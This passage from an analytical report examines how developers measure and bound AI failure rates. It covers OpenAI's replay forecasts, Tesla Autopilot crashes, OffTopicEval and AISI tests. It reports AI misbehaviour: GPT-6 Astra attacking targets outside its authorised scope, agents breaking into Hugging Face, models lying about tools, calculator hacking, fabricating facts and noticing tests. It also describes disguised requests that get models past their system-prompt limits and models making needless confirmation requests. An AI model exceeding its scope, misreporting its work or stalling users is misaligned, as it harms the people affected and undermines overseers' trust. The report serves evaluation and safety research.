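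A fixed list of topics can hide differences that matter for safety. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a later study with the same main title that covers India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, applied OpenAI's 24 topics and then used software to form separate clusters for each country. The clusters revealed common uses, including health, translation, religious questions and earning money online, that the list had put under generic topics. If a question about a child's fever and a question about bus times both count as seeking information, readers can learn little about either from one failure rate for that topic.

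Developers can count the actions that agents take. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions by agents that customers built on the company's models, and about 500,000 sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming agent. Nearly half of the actions by customers' agents were in software engineering, and about 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

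These shares depend on the unit of counting. Anthropic sampled individual actions because it cannot reliably link one customer's separate requests into a session. An agent that makes 500 small edits to a file therefore counts 500 times, while one that sends a single payment counts once. A deployer who wants a failure rate per task cannot use these shares.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

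Logs show how people used the previous model, but a developer needs a failure rate for the next one before releasing it. Williams and colleagues estimate this rate by running the new model on conversations people had with the previous one.

To forecast how often GPT-5.4 will misbehave after release, researchers take a random sample of users' messages to GPT-5.2 and keep each conversation up to that message. GPT-5.4 then writes a new reply to each, under conditions as close as possible to the real service. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. The researchers add any it finds to their list, finalise the grading instructions for each kind, and have a model grade the replies. For example, if a user asked whether the local swimming pool was open, and GPT-5.4's search failed and it made up the opening hours, that would count as lying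 about tools. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. After the release, the same grader marks a sample of real replies, and the researchers compare the two rates.

They applied this to about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, covering 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence. The others include the model claiming to have finished work it hasn't done, and reasoning aloud that it is in a test.

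The forecasts for GPT-5.4 varied a good deal in quality. All the figures below are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
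| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But the real rate of calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as though it had searched for something, was 21 times the forecast. A developer who relied on that forecast would have expected calculator hacking to nearly disappear, when it actually tripled.

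OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases studied, with the worst errors roughly ten times larger. For GPT-5.4, however, the forecasts did no better overall than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. They were closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the statistical test the researchers had chosen in advance did not support the method. The forecasts did better where the real rate had changed by at least half, coming closer for 8 of 11 kinds. These cases matter most, but a developer can identify them only after the release.

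The method has a clearer advantage over OpenAI's older tests, which use prompts that had previously made models misbehave. In the 13 cases across three releases where a rate changed by at least half, the replays predicted the direction of the change 12 times and the older tests 7 times. The shop's arithmetic suggests roughly this result, because a set of difficult prompts is a poor sample of what people ask.

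Williams and colleagues published their forecasts in a public registry on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the method after the release and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The forecasts in the table are therefore blind, but some of the work behind them was done after the release. The team later found and corrected two mistakes in the figures they were comparing against, both of which had made their method look better than it was.

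Agents are harder to replay because their next step depends on the state of files, websites and other programs. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent, so the researchers had another model simulate the tools, using the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a store of past tool responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used its coding agent. When a judge model compared a real session with a simulated one, it picked the simulated one as real 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without the extra material, the figure was 11.6%. This shows that the simulated sessions look realistic to a model, which is weaker evidence than a forecast that came true.

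### Drawing a region around the data

A sample of past situations doesn't determine whether a new, unusual request is similar enough to them for the measured rate to apply. Engineers at the German Aerospace Center have a way to decide this for systems whose conditions they can measure. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) derives an operational design domain from records of operation, whereas engineers usually write one from expert knowledge.

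They treat each recorded condition as a point whose coordinates are measurements, such as altitude and speed. Around each point they place a smooth bump, which has a height of 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. If a₁ to a_N are the heights of the N bumps at some new condition, its score is:

score = 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) … (1 − a_N)

A condition is inside the domain if its score reaches a threshold. Engineers decide what share of valid conditions they are willing to exclude by mistake, then set the threshold using held-out records. If they know a condition lies outside the domain, the method narrows the nearby bumps until that condition scores safely below the threshold.

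The shop could try this on the length of its conversations. Suppose it has records of conversations with 10 and 14 messages, and gives each a bell-shaped bump with a standard deviation of two messages. A 12-message conversation gets 0.61 from each bump, so its score is 1 − 0.39², or about 0.85. A 20-message conversation scores about 0.01. With a threshold of 0.5, the shop's measured rate would apply to the 12-message conversation, even though the shop has no record of one that length, but not to the 20-message conversation.

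This gives the shop a boundary that software can check while the agent runs, which a sample alone doesn't provide. Christensen and colleagues merge repeated records and ignore how often each condition occurred when they draw the region. A condition that occurred once therefore extends the domain as much as one that occurs every day, whereas Clio may drop the rare one for privacy. Because the region has no operational profile, the shop still needs the counts to calculate a rate.

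Someone also has to decide which recorded conditions the domain should include, since a record of an aircraft flying through a storm is a poor reason to permit flight in storms.

The method is harder to apply to what people say. Christensen and colleagues tested it on artificial data and on a real aviation case, where conditions are numerical. Software can also turn a message into numbers, but messages with similar numbers may carry quite different risks. "Refund my card" and "refund my new card" differ by one word, but a thief would send the second. For now, the method suits the measurable parts of a conversation, such as its length, its language or the amount of a refund.

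### When the mix moves

The obvious objection to basing the rate on measured use is that use changes. Chatterji and colleagues estimate that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025. Most of the change came from existing users changing their habits, so a developer tracking only the same people would still have seen use change.

Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to one in 100,000 work messages and to ten in 100,000 other messages. The shift toward non-work messages would raise its overall rate from 5.8 to 7.6 per 100,000. Traffic also grew from 451 million to 2,627 million messages a day, so harmful replies would rise from about 26,000 a day to 199,000.

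Changes in price and product can alter the mix faster. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026, and Anthropic thinks this may help explain why Claude Code's longest runs got shorter. People also use a product differently as they get used to it. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they do so in more than 40%. A failure rate measured while most users were checking every step would describe a more cautious group than the deployer has a year later.

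The best reply comes from OpenAI's study of why its forecasts went wrong. Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This made the mix of conversations correct, so any remaining error came from the replay itself. Most of the largest errors remained. They estimate that, with a perfect replay, using GPT-5.2's conversations instead would have caused a worst error of a factor of about 2.5. A mix that is a few months old can therefore be a tolerable guide when one chat model replaces a similar one. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same after a sudden jump in what a model can do, such as when it gains new tools.

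They also found that rates often changed more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Some of this may come from OpenAI's changes to its system prompts, so it is hard to say how much is due to users. Either way, a rate measured in March may be wrong in April even if no new model comes out.

A claim that states its date and mix of conversations stays true of that period, even if use later changes. If the developer also publishes a rate for each kind of conversation, a deployer can reweight those rates to match its own mix, as Wiesbrock proposes for trains. This works only while the deployer's mix contains the same kinds of conversation in different proportions. If people start having a new kind of conversation, it has no measured rate, and a region like Christensen's could at best provide a warning.

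### Rare uses and rare failures

OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

Finding a new kind of failure takes even more data than measuring a known one. Williams and colleagues claim that, for GPT-5.4, no new kind of misaligned behaviour occurred in ChatGPT traffic more often than about once in 35,000 replies. They sampled about 700,000 replies and assumed that their audit would spot any behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour with a true rate of one in 35,000 would appear about 20 times on average, and fewer than ten times in only about 0.5% of samples. If there were at most ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The arithmetic is correct, but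 the audit has only one success so far, which is that it would have caught calculator hacking, the only new misbehaviour the team knows of in these releases.

A larger sample helps, and replaying more conversations mainly takes more computing power. Williams and colleagues also suggest over-sampling conversations that are likely to go wrong, as Zhao does. Neither method can catch a failure that occurs only in a situation nobody has yet been in.

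Some developers deliberately exclude rare uses from their usage studies. Anthropic left out clusters with too few actions or customers, so a dangerous task that three companies perform would not appear in its study of agents. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, excluded countries with fewer than 50 users in its data to protect privacy. It also excluded anyone with fewer than five conversations and sampled at most 250 users per country. This makes countries easier to compare, but a tester would have to reweight the sample before using it as a profile of the product. Stating the mix of uses alongside a failure rate doesn't solve the problem of excluded uses, because nobody counted them.

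### When the grader is wrong

GPT-5 Thinking graded all the replies in OpenAI's forecasts, both before and after release. If it misses half of the lies about tools in the replays, it will probably miss about half in real conversations too, so the forecast will match the outcome even though both are about half the true rate. Agreement between the two shows that the replay was realistic, but the grader could still be wrong.

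False alarms distort a measured rate more when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a model encourages self-harm in 10 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. The grader will flag about 110 replies per 100,000, about 100 of them mistakenly. OpenAI had checked its graders for earlier safety documents, but a check on a few hundred replies could easily miss an error rate of one in 1,000.

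The grader has to read the model's reasoning to identify some misbehaviour. For example, a made-up fact counts as fabricated only if the model indicated in its reasoning that the fact wasn't true. If a later model reveals less in its reasoning, the measured rate will fall even if the model makes up just as many facts. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

Anthropic has a similar problem with its own classifier. Claude classified 73% of the agent actions as having a person involved in some way, but in checks it sometimes reported a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats the figure as an upper limit. Privacy rules prevent its staff from correcting the figure by reading the underlying data. A developer can state the grader and its known error rates in a dated claim so that readers can allow for them, but only people with access to the conversations can find errors that the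 developer missed.

### Customers missing from the sample

OpenAI's forecasts do not cover the bank's or the shop's customers. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments, temporary chats, and all traffic through the interface that companies build their own services on. Their ChatGPT figures also exclude anyone who has refused to let OpenAI train on their conversations, and these may well be the people with the most sensitive things to discuss.

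Chatterji and colleagues also excluded deleted conversations, people who gave their age as under 18, and accounts that OpenAI had banned. These exclusions are reasonable for a study of the economy, but a developer who used the study's usage mix as the profile for a safety claim would leave out many of the people most likely to misuse the model and some of those it could most easily harm.

OpenAI acknowledges in *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) that its figures for consumer accounts understate use at work and in education. Its *Signals individual data*, which continues the usage study up to September 2026, includes a similar warning about business and technical use.

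A stated mix answers this objection rather well if the developer lists the exclusions. The claim then covers text conversations from consenting consumers, and nobody should apply it to a bank. Once the bank has its own logs, it can run the same procedure on them and state its own rate, which would supply the operational profile missing from its Agent Reliability Profile.

### What outsiders can check

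OpenAI reports that 207 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies contained lies about tools. People outside the company can see OpenAI's prediction in the public registry, but they cannot check the reported rate.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried replacing OpenAI's logs with public conversations from WildChat. This dataset contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, whose users agreed to publication in exchange for free access to ChatGPT's models. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of them with five OpenAI models, and 95% of the predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. In the parallel test by Williams and colleagues, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

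A public set of conversations can thus be used to tell a common failure from a rare one, but not to confirm a figure like 207. It is also least accurate for agents. The errors were about 37 times larger for six kinds of misbehaviour closely tied to using tools, such as lying about them, than for the rest. WildChat's conversations are mostly short chats without tools, and 3% of the sample consisted of a single greeting.

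Users can also donate their own records. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), researchers built a tool that uses a model to analyse the ChatGPT or Claude histories people upload. The donors increasingly asked the models to make decisions for them or to interpret events in their lives. Such donations let outsiders track changes in the mix of uses without a developer's permission, though people who donate their histories may differ from those who would not.

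Sheahan and Carroll want developers to collect newer public conversations, with consent and with tools included, and to test them against private logs. An outside evaluator could then estimate a rate for any developer's model and know roughly how far off the estimate might be. The developer would still have to supply the size of that error, because only the developer can see the real rate.

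## Whether a system stays in its domain when users choose the setting

A failure rate that holds only inside a domain is little use to someone who encounters the system outside it. If a passenger in a driverless taxi requests a trip that would leave the area the taxi can handle, the operator's software declines it. In a car with driver assistance, the maker describes the domain in the owner's manual, but the driver chooses the road. A chat product is more like driver assistance, because its users choose the subject and many will never have read the developer's terms.

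### The Autopilot crashes

The long public record on Tesla's Autopilot shows what drivers do with a written domain. Autopilot is a Level 2 system that keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead while the driver supervises. *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, a 2020 crash report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, lists the conditions in Tesla's manual. Autopilot was for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic, not for city streets, winding roads with sharp curves, or bad weather with poor visibility. The software did not check the type of road and would engage anywhere with adequate lane markings.

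In May 2016, near Williston in Florida, a lorry turned across the path of a Tesla on Autopilot. The car went under the trailer, killing the Tesla's driver. He was on a highway with junctions, outside the conditions the manual gave for using Autopilot. According to KQED, he had his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37.5 minutes that the system was on. In 2017 the NTSB, which investigates accidents but cannot order changes, recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers add safeguards to limit such systems to the conditions they were designed for. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said that Tesla had let the driver use Autopilot outside its intended environment (Fortune, 2017). He thought carmakers could use GPS maps to prevent this.

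Almost three years later, another Tesla driver died in much the same way at Delray Beach, also in Florida. He was on a highway with 34 side roads and driveways in a five-mile stretch, and he switched on Autopilot's steering less than ten seconds before his car hit a crossing lorry. The system detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, but at 69 mph it would have warned him only after about 25 seconds. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the lorry driver's failure to give way and the Tesla driver's inattention. It listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor.

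Five of the six carmakers told the NTSB what they were doing about its recommendation, but Tesla did not formally respond. During the investigation of another crash, Tesla told investigators that domain limits did not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It added that an attentive driver could use Autopilot safely on undivided roads.

SAE International's standard supports only half of this. It leaves the choice of road to the driver, but it still gives a Level 2 feature a limited domain. Tesla and the NTSB disagreed mainly about how people behave. Tesla relied on drivers to know the limits and keep watching the road. In its report on the other crash, the NTSB cited research showing that people are poor at monitoring a machine that usually works, and concluded that Tesla had created "a system designed to fail because of the foreseeable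 misuse of the system".

Enforcing the domain would not have prevented every crash. The NTSB investigated two more from 2018, both on Californian freeways, the type of road the manual recommends. In Culver City, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across its lane. In Mountain View, Autopilot steered into the wedge of road between a freeway and its exit, sped up, and hit a damaged crash barrier at about 71 mph. The driver, who was probably playing a game on his phone, died. Some of the lane markings there had faded, so it is debatable whether the car was inside its domain. Of the four crashes, only the two in Florida clearly happened outside the domain.

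### The regulator's findings and the recall

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates car safety in the United States. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked it to develop a way to verify that carmakers enforce their domains. NHTSA replied that it had no plans to do so and would act if it found a defect. The NTSB later wrote that the Delray Beach crash might not have happened if NHTSA had agreed.

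NHTSA opened an investigation of Autopilot in August 2021, which NHTSA's *PE21-020 Upgrade to EA22-002 Detailed Summary* attributes to an accumulation of crashes. Its findings appear in NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024). Investigators analysed 956 crashes and set aside 489, mostly because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was off. They sorted the remaining 467 into three patterns:

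- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid, or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, for example in the wet.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off the automatic steering by accident.

NHTSA found that drivers in the low-grip crashes had been using Autopilot outside Tesla's recommendations. It also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. According to NHTSA, Autopilot did so much of the driving, and was so easy to switch on, that drivers trusted it more than its weak checks on their attention justified.

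Nearly a third of the 467 crashes happened in low-grip conditions, but the summary does not relate crashes to distance driven, so readers cannot tell how much more dangerous Autopilot was in them.

After two months of meetings with NHTSA, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars in December 2023, nearly all those it had sold in the United States with Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) covers models going back to 2012. According to Automotive Fleet, Tesla still described Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, but the remedy did not confine it to them. In *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, Tesla promised more prominent alerts, extra checks on drivers who used the feature on other roads, and eventual suspension of access for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

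NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened a new one the same day into whether the recall had worked. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts 20 crashes of the same three types after the remedy. Part of the remedy was optional, and drivers could easily reverse it. In NHTSA's tests with the car's camera obscured, the warnings began no earlier than before the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024). About 98.8% of the recalled cars had received the update by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

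Optional limits have had low uptake elsewhere. The NTSB's Mountain View report cites a survey of iPhone owners, taken after Apple introduced a setting that silences the phone while its owner is driving. Only about one in five had set it to turn on automatically.

NHTSA is also investigating Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving, which needs a supervising driver despite its name. In March 2026 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a stage that typically comes before a recall (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026). In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, the system did not detect that road conditions had impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver, until immediately before impact. According to CBT News, the investigation covers nine crashes, and a Tesla update might have prevented three of them. In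 April 2026 NHTSA closed a separate investigation into a feature for moving the car remotely, which had caused only rare and minor incidents.

A limit on visibility is harder to enforce than a limit on road type. The software can use a map to identify a road with junctions even when the cameras see nothing. But unless the car has another sensor, it must detect fog or glare with the same cameras that those conditions impair. The same difficulty arises when a language model has to decide whether a request falls inside its own domain.

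### Equivalent limits on AI models

Developers and deployers have several ways to keep a model within its domain. The table runs roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Limit | How it works | Who can still get outside |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The developer's terms forbid certain uses, and it may ban accounts that break them | Anyone, until the developer notices |
| System prompt | The deployer tells the model which requests to accept | Anyone whose request the model wrongly accepts |
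| Trained refusals | The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, whatever the system prompt | Anyone who asks for something not covered by the training, or finds wording that gets past it |
| Topic classifier | A separate program checks requests or replies and blocks some of them | Anyone whose request the classifier misjudges |
| Verified access | The developer offers a function only to people it has vetted | Vetted people who misuse it, and anyone who obtains their login |

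A usage policy serves the same purpose as the owner's manual. Banning an account, like Tesla's suspension of inattentive drivers, happens only after a violation. A topic classifier is closer to the map check that Sumwalt wanted because it is separate from the model that does the task, though it can still make mistakes.

Trained refusals usually cover harms that a developer wants to prevent everywhere, such as help with weapons. They don't stop a bank's assistant from discussing football, so the deployer depends on the system prompt and perhaps a classifier to exclude ordinary subjects.

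OpenAI uses verified access for GPT-6 Astra. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. This suits a dangerous function with few legitimate users. A bank can verify its customers' identities, but that doesn't determine what they will ask. All of these limits are weaker than withholding a tool.

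### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The EU's AI Act directly addresses whether a written limit is enough. It defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as set out in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. The provider therefore writes its own domain, as a carmaker does. The Act also defines *reasonably foreseeable misuse* as use that departs from the intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

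When the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems take effect, providers will have to assess the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and design the system so that people can oversee it in either case. A provider who knew that customers routinely ignored the manual couldn't answer, as Tesla did, that the choice was the customers'. This is close to the NTSB's position, although the Act does not require a provider to block every foreseeable misuse.

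A general-purpose product leaves more room to shift responsibility to the user. Suppose a recruiter uses a chat product to rank job applicants, a high-risk use that the product's terms forbid. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on the provider's duties, so those duties fall on the recruiter. The original provider must normally help, for example by supplying information, but not if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

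A provider can thus reduce its duties with one sentence in its terms, even though the product will still rank job applicants as readily as before. The provider keeps any duties it has for the underlying model. But the stated purpose doesn't show a regulator how often people use the product for hiring.

### Whether models recognise off-topic requests

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) tested whether models keep to a domain stated in a system prompt. They built 21 assistants from each model, including ones for staff questions about human resources, banking and medical appointments. Each system prompt described the assistant's role, what it should answer and what it must refuse. It also included rules for resisting manipulation and examples of good replies.

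Each assistant received 50 legitimate questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. Another model then rewrote each off-topic question to look like the assistant's normal business while asking for the same information. Lei and colleagues repeated the tests in Chinese and Hindi. In total, an open model (one whose developer publishes it for anyone to run) faced over 220,000 requests, about 94% of them disguised.

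The table gives results in English for some of the models, all of which are now at least a year old.

| Model | Legitimate requests accepted | Plain off-topic requests refused | Disguised off-topic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
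| Mistral (24B) | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The two best models refused nearly everything they should have. Most of the others had a serious weakness. GPT-4o mini refused most disguised off-topic requests, but also a third of legitimate ones. Refusals averaged about 70% for plain off-topic questions and 26% for disguised ones across the 12 open models that Lei and colleagues compare by family.

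The overall score is the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate for legitimate requests and the average refusal rate for two types of off-topic request, plain and disguised. GPT-5 scores 89 out of 100 even though it answered more than a third of the disguised requests. The score gives the two types equal weight, but a deployer's customers probably won't send them in equal numbers.

The separate rates are more useful to a deployer. If 2% of the shop's requests are off-topic, and its agent refuses them as reliably as GPT-5 refuses plain ones, about 32 off-topic requests would get through in every 100,000 requests the shop receives. By the leakage arithmetic, the shop could not then claim a failure rate as low as one in 100,000 without testing how the agent handles those requests.

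A model that has left its domain once is also more likely to do so again. Lei and colleagues got each of five models, acting as the human resources assistant, to accept one disguised off-topic request, then sent it more requests, both plain and disguised. Llama-3.3's refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 53.0% for plain off-topic requests and from 68.9% to 2.8% for disguised ones. Mistral still refused nearly all plain requests, but its refusal rate for disguised ones fell from 92.9% to 29.2%. Off-topic requests within a conversation are therefore not independent trials, and a tester who starts a new conversation for every request will miss this effect.

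Llama-3.3 refused 68.9% of disguised requests as the human resources assistant, but 4.2% on average across all 21 assistants. The subject or the wording of the system prompt seems to affect refusal rates a great deal, so a good result for one deployer's assistant is weak evidence about another's.

### The cost of reminding the model

Lei and colleagues tried two simple remedies. The first added a line after the user's message telling the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The second told the model to restate the request in its simplest form before responding, to remove any disguise. The next table shows the effect of the system prompt reminder in English.

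| Model | Disguised requests refused, before and after | Legitimate requests accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 4% → 85% | 100% → 98% |
| Qwen-3 (30B) | 24% → 97% | 85% → 86% |
| GPT-5 | 63% → 73% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37% → 94% | 97% → 57% |
| Gemma-3 (27B) | 18% → 69% | 74% → 37% |

Adding a one-sentence reminder fixed most of the problem for Llama-3.3 and Qwen-3, with almost no downside. The other two smaller models stayed in their domain largely by refusing legitimate requests too. In Hindi, the reminder cut Mistral's acceptance of legitimate requests from 67% to 19%.

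Restating the request had milder effects than the reminder. It raised Llama-3.3's combined score by 23 points rather than 41, and lowered Gemma-3's by six. Letting a model reason before replying was no more dependable. The 30B version of Qwen-3 went from refusing 24% of disguised requests to 93%, while the 32B version went from 17% to 4%. A deployer therefore has to test the exact model, language and remedy it plans to use.

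The test also leaves out the hardest cases, which are requests near the boundary of the domain. Three people checked the legitimate questions, and Lei and colleagues kept only those that all three judged to be inside the domain. The off-topic questions came from exams. The bank customer's request for an account that her violent husband cannot find would probably not have appeared in either set. The results show how well models recognise requests that are clearly outside a domain, including disguised ones.

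The exam questions are harmless too. Lei and colleagues argue that an assistant that answers a forbidden but harmless question has failed to keep to its limits, and so may break more important ones. That is plausible, and the drop in refusals after a first lapse gives it some support. But a model might answer forbidden trivia and still refuse a forbidden money transfer, so a deployer should test it on the requests that would do damage.

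### Checking driving images against a written domain

A separate checker, rather than the model that answers, could decide whether a request falls within the domain. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum tested general-purpose models as checkers on images from cars. They wanted to sort recorded data for engineers, but their results also indicate how well such a model might detect when a system is outside its domain.

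The researchers began with the published domains of ten driver-assistance features. GMC excludes rain from one feature's domain, comma.ai excludes heavy rain, and Tesla uses "rain" for Full Self-Driving and "heavy rain" for other features. None of the three companies' descriptions included a measurement like ISO's limit in millimetres per hour.

They then focused on comma.ai's openpilot, which steers using camera images, and broke its domain into 11 conditions. Several researchers labelled 1,500 images by hand. They disagreed so often, for example over what counts as a sharp curve, that they had to meet, write rules and label everything again. The written domain also included scenes that can't have been intended, such as a hiking trail, because no condition excluded them.

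Two of the three sets of images came from comma.ai, and 46.4% and 42.4% of the images sampled from them fell outside the company's own domain. These figures overstate the problem because the researchers chose equal numbers of images on which different versions of openpilot agreed and disagreed sharply about steering. In the data as a whole, images with agreement were six to seven times as common as those with sharp disagreement. If that ratio held in each set, reweighting would reduce the shares to about 30% and 20%, which are still large for data that the maker collected to develop the system.

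For the automated check, Hildebrandt and colleagues turned each condition into a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image shows an intersection. A model answered every question for each image, and an image counted as inside the domain only if it passed them all. They used ChatGPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, and a smaller open model called Vicuna.

The best result was a gain of 147% over a human baseline, but this measures how efficiently an engineer can review images. Suppose an engineer wants to find steering failures that happened inside the domain, because those are the ones to fix. By reviewing a random 10% of the failure images, the engineer would find about 10% of these failures. By reviewing only the 10.0% that ChatGPT-4V marked as inside the domain, the engineer would find 24.7%, or 2.47 times as many, but would miss the 75.3% that the model did not mark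 as inside the domain.

ChatGPT-4V classified as inside the domain 104 (about 14%) of the 761 images that people judged to be outside it, and 294 (about 40%) of the 739 they judged to be inside. As a live check, it would have switched the system off most of the time on roads where it should work, and left it on for one in seven out-of-domain images. The model dates from 2023, and newer ones should do better, but a better model cannot settle which images belong in the domain, since the people who labelled them needed extra rules to agree with each other.

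### When the system leaves by itself

A car usually leaves its domain because of the driver or the weather. The Mountain View crash was a partial exception, since Autopilot itself steered the car into the wedge, but it did so because it had located the lane incorrectly. An AI agent can leave its domain while doing its task competently, because it chooses its own next step and some steps lead outside the domain. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face during a test.

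The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how often models exceed their authorised scope in one simulated setting. The Next Web (2026) reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack on targets outside its authorised scope without being asked to, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

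Neither figure is an estimate of what customers will experience, because the attacks took place entirely in simulation and AISI had removed the classifiers that OpenAI relies on for protection. The figures do indicate how many attacks the classifiers would have to stop. If they caught 99% of such attacks, about three in every 1,000 runs in the same setting would still end in an attack. Two models are too few to show whether the rate grows as models become more capable.

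OpenAI has since treated the problem as a reason not to release a model. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, said that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Hawkins would likewise expect a carmaker to hold back a vehicle if it could not show that the vehicle stopped at the edge of its domain.

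A claim limited to a domain could leave these events out. Suppose the shop promises at most one failure in 10,000 tasks within the agent's authorised scope, and the agent breaks into the courier's computers to find a missing parcel. The break-in happened outside the scope, so on a literal reading it doesn't count, and the shop would still have kept its promise. To avoid this, the claim has to count any exit that the agent causes as a failure inside the domain, because the task began there. Off-topic requests from customers can stay in the separate count of leakage.

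### Evidence that would settle the question

For cars, the most useful missing figure is mileage. If carmakers reported how many miles people drive with assistance on roads inside and outside the written domain, a regulator could calculate a crash rate for each and compare makers that enforce road type with those that leave it to the driver. The comparison would have to include crashes that happen after the software refuses to engage, since enforcement could move some crashes to unassisted driving. The NTSB's recommendation would have much stronger support if total crashes per mile fell with enforcement.

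A deployer of a chat assistant can collect its own evidence. It needs a sample of real requests that people have labelled as inside or outside the domain, including those the labellers disagree on, and a record of which ones the assistant answered. Suppose again that 2% of the shop's requests are off-topic. To answer at most one off-topic request per 100,000 total requests, the assistant must refuse all but one in 2,000 of the off-topic ones. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes about 6,000 off-topic requests with none answered, which means collecting about 300,000 ordinary requests. GPT-5 answered about one in 60 plain off-topic questions, so it would have failed this test by a wide margin.

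That sample would provide no evidence about thieves, so the shop should limit its claim to honest customers unless hired attackers also fail to persuade the assistant to leave its domain.

An agent needs tests in the form that customers will use, with the same tools, permissions and classifiers, and on tasks where leaving the domain would make the job easier. Testers would have to count every exit, whether or not it did harm. A run of 30,000 independent trials without an exit would support a claim of at most one exit in 10,000 such tasks. If exits occurred every few hundred trials, the deployer could not rely on the model to stay in the domain and would have to enforce the limits in software. Because agents may recognise a test, the testers would also need to compare their count with logs of live work.

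## Whether a rate measured inside a domain holds throughout it

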